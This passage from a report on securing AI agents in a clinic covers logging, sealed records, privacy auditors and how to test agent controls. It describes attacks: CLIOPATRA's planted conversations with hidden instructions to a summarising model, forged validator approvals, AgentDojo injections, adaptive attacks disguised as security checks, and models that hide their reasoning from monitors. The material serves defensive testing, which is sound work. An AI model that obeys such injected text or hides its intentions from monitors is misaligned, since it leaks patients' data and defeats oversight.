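| Which patient's record did the agent open? | Yes | Yes |
| Which rule allowed the payment, and who approved it? | Yes | Only if the gateway adds it |
| What did the agent tell the patient? | Only if it used a fixed text | Yes |
| Why did the agent do it? | No | Only if its reasoning text is accurate |

Decision records still reveal people's working habits, so the clinic should use pseudonyms in them, restrict searches and set an expiry date.

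### Sealing the content

For some actions, such as free-text replies to patients, the clinic may later need the content. It can keep this content in a form that no single person can read. Suppose it does so for 3,000 calls a day, which adds 150 MB. The gateway handles each one as follows:

1. It creates a random key k and encrypts the content with it.
2. It splits the key by choosing a random string a of the same length and computing b = k ⊕ a, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. It encrypts a for the privacy officer and b for an elected staff representative, then deletes its own copies of k, a and b. Either half alone looks random, but together they give back the key, because a ⊕ b = k.
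3. It puts a fingerprint of the encrypted content in the decision record rᵢ and links the record to the one before it by computing hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ). H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint.
4. Every hour, it sends the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor.
5. To open an item, an investigator names the case, the item and the reason. If both key holders agree, software decrypts that item only and adds the opening to the chain.
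6. After 30 days, the gateway deletes the encrypted content and both halves of the key, unless an open case needs them. The decision record stays, so the chain still verifies.

Both holders should also replace their own keys every month and destroy the old ones a month later, which makes forgotten backups unreadable. Each needs a deputy in case of illness.

Suppose an administrator wants to erase his approval of a false supplier. Changing that record changes its fingerprint and every later one. He could recompute the whole chain, but the result wouldn't match the copies the auditor already has. The chain exposes tampering but doesn't prevent it. The auditor also can't use it to detect an entry the gateway left out, or to check that an entry was true when written. The gateway sees the content before sealing it, so an attacker who controls the gateway can copy everything from then on.

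### Learning from many conversations at once

Some questions, such as which tasks the agents handle badly, don't concern any one person. Anthropic built a tool called Clio (now Anthropic Insights) to answer such questions about conversations with Claude. One model extracts the topic or another feature of each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar results and drops small groups. A second model describes each remaining group, and another model rates the description for privacy. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details might get through several stages if the safeguards failed together.

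In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research teams use the tool to study about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers saw only descriptions of groups of conversations and counts. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

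In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a stronger attacker on their own copy of Clio. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's disease. If Clio drops groups of fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49 that resemble the target's. Clio then keeps the group only if the target's conversation joins it, and hidden instructions in the planted text tell the summarising model to name the disease.

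The researchers attacked 100 invented medical conversations, each mixed with 1,000 real ones from a public dataset. When Claude models ran the copy, the best attack identified the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts. A more cautious version answered in 17% of cases and was right every time. When the attacker knew five symptoms and the tool analysed 100,000 conversations, the cautious attack still worked on two of the 100 targets. Across four families of models, the privacy-rating model flagged none of the 163 descriptions that revealed a disease, and gave more than half of them its top privacy rating.

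Anthropic considers planting conversations impractical because it publishes the sampling period only after a study, draws a random sample from a very large volume of traffic, and has staff review every description. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and they cite claims that malicious actors routinely insert very large numbers of conversations into Claude. Anthropic's argument is fairly convincing for a service of its size, but the same safeguards wouldn't protect a clinic with 200 staff, where a curious employee could easily plant 49 requests.

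*Differential privacy* provides a mathematical limit instead. It adds randomness to a result so that one conversation can change the probability of any outcome only slightly. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one conversation, and any set of outcomes S, the method M must satisfy

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ,

where a smaller ε gives stronger protection and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. *Urania* (2025) introduced a Clio-like system with this guarantee. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked it with ε = 25, the cautious attack's answers were right 48% of the time with Claude models, instead of 100%. The formal guarantee at that setting is almost empty, since e²⁵ is about 72 billion, and the researchers agree that such values are too weak for real use. Smaller values add more noise, and Urania already misses more topics than Clio at weak settings. It also protects single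 conversations, so someone who has many gets less protection.

Google has since applied Urania to requests for its Nano Banana image generator. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) claims that the guarantee makes it "impossible" for the language model to reveal sensitive data. But differential privacy only limits how much the results can reveal, and the limit depends on ε.

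Noisy counts are often enough for the clinic. If each employee adds at most one to a weekly count of refused requests, adding random noise with an average size of 2 gives ε = 0.5. This noise leaves a count of 120 useful and keeps a count of 3 from revealing much about any one employee.

Aggregates also hide mistakes. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and the errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The outside groups first tested their questions on public conversations, but some that worked there still gave misleading results on conversations with Claude.

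### Processing that the operator cannot read

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, is meant to keep no user content. The device uses attestation to check a server's software, then encrypts the request for that server. An outside company relays the request and hides the device's network address. The device shows that it may use the service by attaching a one-time token. Apple signed the token without seeing it, so Apple can't match it to an account. The server deletes the request after answering it.

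In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) examined the software on Apple's devices and altered the tokens to see what the servers would accept. The devices used the published protocol, but the servers' checks were looser than Apple's documentation suggested. "One-time" tokens worked between two and five times, and the servers accepted tokens from another device and skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's source code. The server that processes a request also receives enough token data to link requests from the same device. These faults weaken the protection against abuse and tracking, though none let the researchers read anyone's requests.

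The servers' answers didn't depend on earlier requests. This is consistent with Apple storing nothing, but a server could keep requests without using them in its answers. Apple publishes the server software for inspection, but Dittmar and colleagues point out that outsiders can't rebuild it from complete source code and compare the result. Users also can't tell when a task leaves their device, and they can't restrict the system to local models.

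Even a service that keeps no content needs operational logs, and these can leak. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists a program that filters what the servers may log, to prevent accidental disclosure. In May 2026 Apple disclosed a flaw that could let an attacker with a privileged network position get sensitive information, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026). Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that the attacker could have redirected data about the servers' AI processing to an outside machine, and that Apple paid the finder $150,000. The clinic should therefore check what a supplier's servers log as well as what they store.

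### How much a privacy auditor must read

A clinic might use software to watch for privacy violations, but that software needs access to the private data. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes an auditor that runs on the user's own machine. Four language models turn a written privacy policy into rules about what an agent may collect, use, disclose and keep. The auditor then captures the traffic between the agent, its model and its tools, looks for personal data, and can block a disclosure that breaks the rules.

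In one test without AudAgent, agents based on four models all refused to enter a US Social Security number into a web search. When the researchers disguised the search tool as one for saving files, only the agent running on GPT-4o still refused. AudAgent blocks these disclosures with a fixed rule if it recognises the number. It found 75% of the personal data in one test set and 52% in another, although it had access to all the text. It added at most about half a second per task, excluding start-up time.

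In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a more ambitious auditor on 389 tasks that used working email, chat and calendar services and invented personal data. After each read, a language model lists the facts the agent has seen. Before each outgoing message, the model checks whether each fact suits the recipient and purpose, then lets it through, makes it vaguer or blocks it.

| Condition, average of five models | Tasks with a leak |
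|---|---|
| No protection | 46.8% |
| Instruction to respect privacy | 43.0% |
| Auditor that looks for identifying data | 26.5% |
| Auditor that asks whether the task needs each fact | 19.7% |
| Auditor that asks whether sharing is appropriate | 17.8% |

The agents' average helpfulness hardly changed. The auditor can catch leaks that a search for names would miss. In one task, it stopped an agent from addressing the user's father as "Dad" in a shared channel, which would have revealed their relationship to everyone there. In another, a colleague asked about a patient's appointment in a public channel, and the auditor rejected two drafts before accepting a reply that did not answer the question.

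The auditor has to read every record the agent reads, and it still missed 29.5% of the protected facts in them. It also roughly doubled the number of tokens processed. Wang and Zhang warn that the auditor lets messages through when it fails, so it can't serve as a security barrier against an attacker who can make it fail. Language models judged the results, and nobody has yet checked their judgments against human ones.

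The auditor hardly changed what the agents read, either. They saw 79.2% of the protected facts without it and 74.2% with its strictest version. Narrow read permissions would address that directly. The clinic could then limit an auditor to outgoing free-text messages, run it on a server already trusted with patient data, and have it delete what it read after each decision.

### The case for inspecting more

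Some harms don't show in any single action. If an agent slowly persuades a clerk to trust a false supplier, the decision records will look ordinary. Aggregate statistics won't reveal the deception either, because one conversation among thousands barely changes the totals. Reading the messages might reveal it before the clerk pays.

A model's reasoning might give an even earlier warning, because the model may write down a plan before acting on it. The reasoning can also help an investigator tell a misunderstanding from deception. In the strongest recent example, OpenAI claims that its reasoning monitor would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face break-in, although the company ran that test with hindsight. The Five Eyes guidance recommends monitoring internal reasoning for similar reasons.

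In statements from 2026, developers support monitoring models' written reasoning but warn that it is becoming less reliable. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from several leading AI companies, explained why this might happen. Models don't necessarily write down everything that influences them. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to hide its intentions, and future models may do more of their reasoning in numbers that people can't read.

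An agent's reasoning is worth investigating when it looks suspicious, but harmless-looking reasoning doesn't show that the agent is safe. A clinic that rents a model may not get the full reasoning, since some providers return only a summary to make their models harder to copy.

### The case against

A store of transcripts can leak. In 2020 Hamburg's data protection authority fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million because managers at a service centre had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. The practice became known when a configuration error made the notes visible across the company for several hours. The managers had also used the notes to make decisions about people's jobs, so employees were harmed even before the leak.

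People may stop asking useful questions if they expect someone else to read them. A nurse might not ask an agent whether she has given the wrong dose if her manager could read the question. Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US surveillance. The finding supports the concern, though other causes may have contributed and reading an encyclopaedia differs from working in a clinic.

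False alarms would probably be the most frequent problem. Suppose one of the clinic's calls each month is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful calls while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Over 30 days and 1.8 million calls, it would raise about 1,800 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones. Someone would have to open 60 harmless transcripts a day, many containing patients' details. The same monitor would be far more useful on the few hundred calls a day that involve unusual payments or free text sent to outsiders.

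### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. An amendment postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

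An agent that only books appointments is unlikely to count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Software that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour is on the high-risk list, so a clinic that used its access logs to score nurses could become subject to the duties for high-risk systems. The logs must help people identify risks and follow how the system operates. The Act doesn't generally require recording every word or all of a model's reasoning, so decision records may cover much of the logging it requires.

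The GDPR allows an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and to keep the data only as long as it needs them. This covers staff as well as patients. But it also requires organisations to protect personal data and show that they comply, which is a good reason to log who opened a patient's record.

Regulators have applied these limits to workplace monitoring. In December 2024 the French authority, CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for filming employees continuously and using software that measured their inactivity and took regular screenshots of their computers. In 2025 the Italian authority fined the Lombardy region €50,000 in a case that involved keeping employees' email metadata for 90 days and their browsing logs for a year. The Italian case shows that a log can be unlawful even if it leaves out content. The clinic should set separate retention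 periods for agents' logs and for records of staff activity, and check national employment law before it starts logging.

### When deeper inspection may begin

The clinic should open content only if one of the triggers below has occurred and it can't answer the question from decision records. It should treat the periods as starting points and adjust them to local law.

| Trigger | Whose material | What an investigator may open | When it ends |
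|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks a rule or causes a loss | That agent, and any agent that received its output | Sealed content from the affected sessions; reasoning from then on | After 14 days at most |
| A specific complaint or discrepancy concerns an employee | That employee | Sealed content of the disputed actions, but no drafts or private messages | After 7 days, with one renewal |
| An agent's reply mentions a listed emergency symptom | That agent | The reply and the patient's question | When a clinician has reviewed the reply |
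| A new agent is on trial with invented patients | That agent | Everything, including its reasoning | Before it receives real data |

Access under the first two rows requires the consent of both key holders, and neither holder may be the employee's manager or a party to the dispute. Their written decision names the person or agent, the question and the end date. The gateway closes access automatically on that date, and renewing it requires new evidence. If a key holder is away and patients are in danger, the clinic can suspend the agent immediately and read its records later.

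Investigators may use what they find only for the case they named, unless it reveals a serious danger to someone. They delete their copies when the case closes, except for evidence the law requires them to keep. The clinic tells the employee about the inspection when it ends. Every three months, it also tells all staff how many times it opened sealed content and how often it found a problem.

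## Testing whether the limits hold

The clinic can test its limits by attempting the forbidden actions itself before its agents receive real patient data, and again whenever it changes a rule, a tool or a model. It shouldn't have to wait for a loss to learn that a limit doesn't work.

### Making the forbidden call directly

Testers usually hide an instruction in an email and see whether the agent follows it. If the agent ignores the instruction, the forbidden call never reaches the gateway, and nobody learns whether the gateway would have stopped it.

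*Compromised-model testing* assumes that an attacker already controls the model. The tester sends a forbidden call using the agent's own credentials. Muruaga, who tested a gateway this way, defends the assumption by citing a competition with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

For the clinic's accounts agent, the test could go like this:

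1. Set up a copy of the payment system with invented suppliers and no real money.
2. Switch off the gateway's rules and send a payment to a supplier who isn't in the register. The payment should go through.
3. Switch the rules on and send the same payment. The gateway should refuse it.
4. Check the balance in the payment system, because an agent's report that it paid nothing may be wrong.
5. Try variations, such as an expired permission, an old approval with a new amount, a call while the log is down, and a direct connection to the payment server.

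Step 2 checks that the attack works without the defense. In one of Muruaga's tests, the attacker tried to remove a user from a chat workspace and failed even without the gateway, so the 0% success rate with the gateway is not evidence that the gateway blocked the attack.

The clinic should repeat the test with a nurse's permissions, because a thief with a nurse's password can do whatever her account allows. The tester uses a test account with those permissions, so that no false entries end up in a real nurse's history. He tries to open the record of a patient who isn't on the day's list, open a 61st record, add a supplier, and connect to the database without going through the gateway. If the gateway stops an agent but the same call works from the test account, the clinic has protected only one route to its records.

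### A reviewer under the attacker's control

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on four agents that work in sequence. A Supervisor passes on each task, a Researcher gathers information, a Validator approves or rejects the action, and an Executor carries it out on a database of 1,000 email headers. The test used 60 tasks, 24 of which were unsafe.

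Two checks protected the Executor. Each approval had to come with a signed token valid for one task and one use. A "policy oracle" then looked up whether the policy permitted the action, without reading anything the agents had retrieved.

In the first attack, the researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals. Every unsafe action went ahead when both checks were off. With both on, the false Validator still approved every unsafe action, but none went ahead.

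The researchers then gave the attacker the signing key and tested each check separately. The policy oracle alone stopped every attack, but the token alone stopped none because the attacker could sign his own tokens. As Safin and colleagues put it, "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". Tokens should still stop an attacker without the key, but the experiment didn't test that.

The researchers first got the 0% with a policy copied from the answer key they also used to grade the results, so the oracle was bound to score perfectly if it followed its instructions. They then wrote a second policy by hand, listing which actions could touch which data, without using the answer key, and again no unsafe action went through. This is better evidence, but the same group wrote the tasks and both policies, and the second policy agreed with the answer key on all 60 tasks.

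A 0% rate therefore shows that the oracle enforced its policy, not that the policy was right. If somebody at the clinic types €100,000 instead of €10,000 as a supplier's weekly limit, a test that takes its expected answers from the same rule will still pass. Someone who hasn't seen the rules should write the list of forbidden actions, starting from the clinic's table of worst outcomes.

In the second attack, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a fake approval. No unsafe action went ahead, even with both checks off, because the Validator treated the fake approval as a warning sign. But the fake approval also made the Validator stricter with honest work, and with the checks on, it blocked 49% of legitimate tasks. Adding an Observer, an extra model call that removes claims of approval before the Validator reads them, cut this to 7%. The fake approvals were easy to spot and the experiment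 used only one model, so the Observer may do worse against a careful attacker.

### What AgentDojo measures

Many researchers test their defences on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office, a Slack chat workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It includes 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and a list of attack goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Each test case pairs a task with a goal from the same setting, so Slack's 21 tasks and 5 goals make 105 cases. The first version had 629 cases in all, and *AgentCap* (2026), a study of agent permissions, used a version with 949.

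The malicious text sits in something the agent has to read for its task. Afterwards, ordinary code checks the outcome, mostly by comparing the simulated accounts, inboxes and calendars before and after. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might mislead it too. They report the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes during one, and the share of cases in which the attacker succeeds.

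The scoring has flaws. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found tasks in which the malicious text overwrites the bill the agent is supposed to pay, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a test in which AgentDojo counted 69 successful attacks in 4,745 runs, although the gateway had refused the calls in 23 of the 69. In the other 46, the agent recommended the attacker's business in its reply, which a check on tool calls can't prevent.

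### When every model passes without a defence

AgentDojo's standard attacks have also become too easy for some current models to resist. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a defence in which the agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell, a programming language with strict rules about what kind of data each function accepts. Before a program runs, a checker rejects it if it breaks these rules. In the paper's main example, the function that adds an entry to a bibliography accepts only "Trusted" entries, and only a lookup in a publications database can create one, so the agent can't save an entry it made up.

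Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5 each resisted the attacks in all 105 Slack cases with the security policy switched off, whichever of three standard wordings the attack used. The test therefore could not distinguish a working defence from one that did nothing.

Zhou and colleagues therefore also forced the models to fail. Whenever a sub-agent received the malicious text, the software replaced its instructions with that text. They ran the 105 cases seven times for each model.

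| Result on the Slack cases, range over four models | Policy off | Policy on |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks that succeeded | 0% | 0% |
| Forced attacks that succeeded | 16–42% | 0% |
| Tasks completed during forced attacks | 67–76% | 40–48% |

Only the forced attacks reveal that the policy does anything, and the last row gives its price.

Other tests also found that few attacks succeeded even without a defence. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), none of the banking attacks succeeded against two current models without a defence, though there were only 20 cases per condition. *GRAD* (2026) found one success in 70 attacks on an undefended DeepSeek model. Small models are still vulnerable. In *CT0* (2026), 18 of 64 attacks succeeded against a model with 4 billion parameters. A clinic that reads "0% on AgentDojo" in a supplier's brochure should ask for the same model's score with the product switched off.

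Even when a model is vulnerable, AgentDojo may fail to separate a strong defence from a weak one. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had a language model rewrite everything GPT-4o received from its tools, leaving out suspicious instructions. This simple filter cut the attack success rate from 58% to zero. They then attacked the filter in three stages, ending with a program that used information about how the filter worked and revised each attack up to ten times. Across the three stages, 30% of the Slack attacks succeeded.

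### What no successes in 609 attempts can show

Muruaga's gateway let 18 of 609 attacks through. Suppose the clinic closes those gaps, repeats the test and sees no successes. If each attack has a chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in 609 attempts is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁹. The upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰⁹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/609) ≈ 0.0049.

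The result is therefore compatible with a success rate of about 0.49%, which would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once in 141 tries. Drug researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on a side effect's rate at 3/n after n patients without one. By this rule, the clinic would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower its limit to 0.1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no side effects doesn't prove that a drug has none, and that it matters how thoroughly the researchers looked.

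The calculation also treats the 609 attempts as independent, but they reuse the same 26 attack goals with different user tasks. If the gateway's result depends only on the goal, the clinic has run only 26 distinct tests, and the upper limit is 11%. Fixed rules make this likely, because they return the same result every time they receive the same call. The clinic learns more from testing a new tool, argument or route than from another hundred repetitions.

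Even these limits are optimistic if attackers adapt. The formula assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, but an attacker can study each refusal, change his approach and reuse whatever works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Most of the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against two of the defences rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. One successful attack presented the malicious steps as a security check that the agent had to complete before the user's task.

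Those two defences work by changing the text the model reads, so the result doesn't carry over directly to rules outside the model. To get past those rules, an attacker has to find a gap in them. The clinic should therefore give its testers the written rules, let them see every refusal, and allow them several days to look for a gap.

### The acceptance list

A system that blocks all work or records everything would score well if the clinic tested only its resistance to attacks. The clinic can require the following five results before using the system. The thresholds are examples for a clinic of this size, not an official standard.

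| Item | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Untested routes | Known routes to a protected resource on which nobody has tried a forbidden call since the last change | None |
| Time to revoke | Time from cancelling a permission to the last call that still works, longest of 20 trials | 5 minutes; zero for payments |
| Legitimate tasks lost | Fall in the share of 200 ordinary tasks completed when the controls are on | 5 percentage points |
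| Approvals | Requests that the busiest approver receives in a day | 10 |
| Personal data | Amount collected per day × days kept, with a list of the fields | 8 GB, and no field without a stated use |

Testing one route of attack may not show how well a model resists another. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) placed identical malicious text either in a tool's output or in the description that tells the model what the tool does. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through outputs and 74.6% through descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% through outputs and 6.8% through descriptions. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 models, the model that was safer against one route was less safe against the other, so a buyer who tested only outputs could have picked the model more vulnerable to malicious descriptions.

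Updates can also open a route that was closed. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 fault in Claude Code, in which the program checked only the first of several joined commands against its list of forbidden ones. The clinic can't count routes it doesn't know about, so it should also pay an outside tester to look for them.

The clinic measures how long it takes to revoke access by having a test agent make a harmless call every second while an administrator cancels its permission. It repeats the test with a sub-agent and with an employee who is already logged in, because their sessions may outlast the cancelled permission.

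In *CT0*, one guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 of 64, but the agent also completed only 13 of 32 ordinary tasks, down from 23. The clinic should compare completed tasks with and without the guard rather than count refusals, since an agent may give up on a task after one refusal or find another way to complete it after five.

**Approvals.** PRUDENTIA measures interruptions per task, but fatigue depends on how many requests each approver receives. If six approvers receive 60 requests a day, the average is 10 each, even if the payments manager receives 40 of the 60.

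**Personal data.** The clinic's decision records take up 18 MB a day, or 3.2 GB if it keeps them for 180 days. Sealed content adds 150 MB a day for 30 days, or 4.5 GB, for a total of 7.7 GB. Size is a crude measure, because a few bytes can reveal a diagnosis. The clinic should therefore name the rule or type of investigation that needs each field, and stop collecting any field that none of them needs. Full transcripts kept for the same 180 days would take up 540 GB and fail the test, no matter how many attacks they helped catch.
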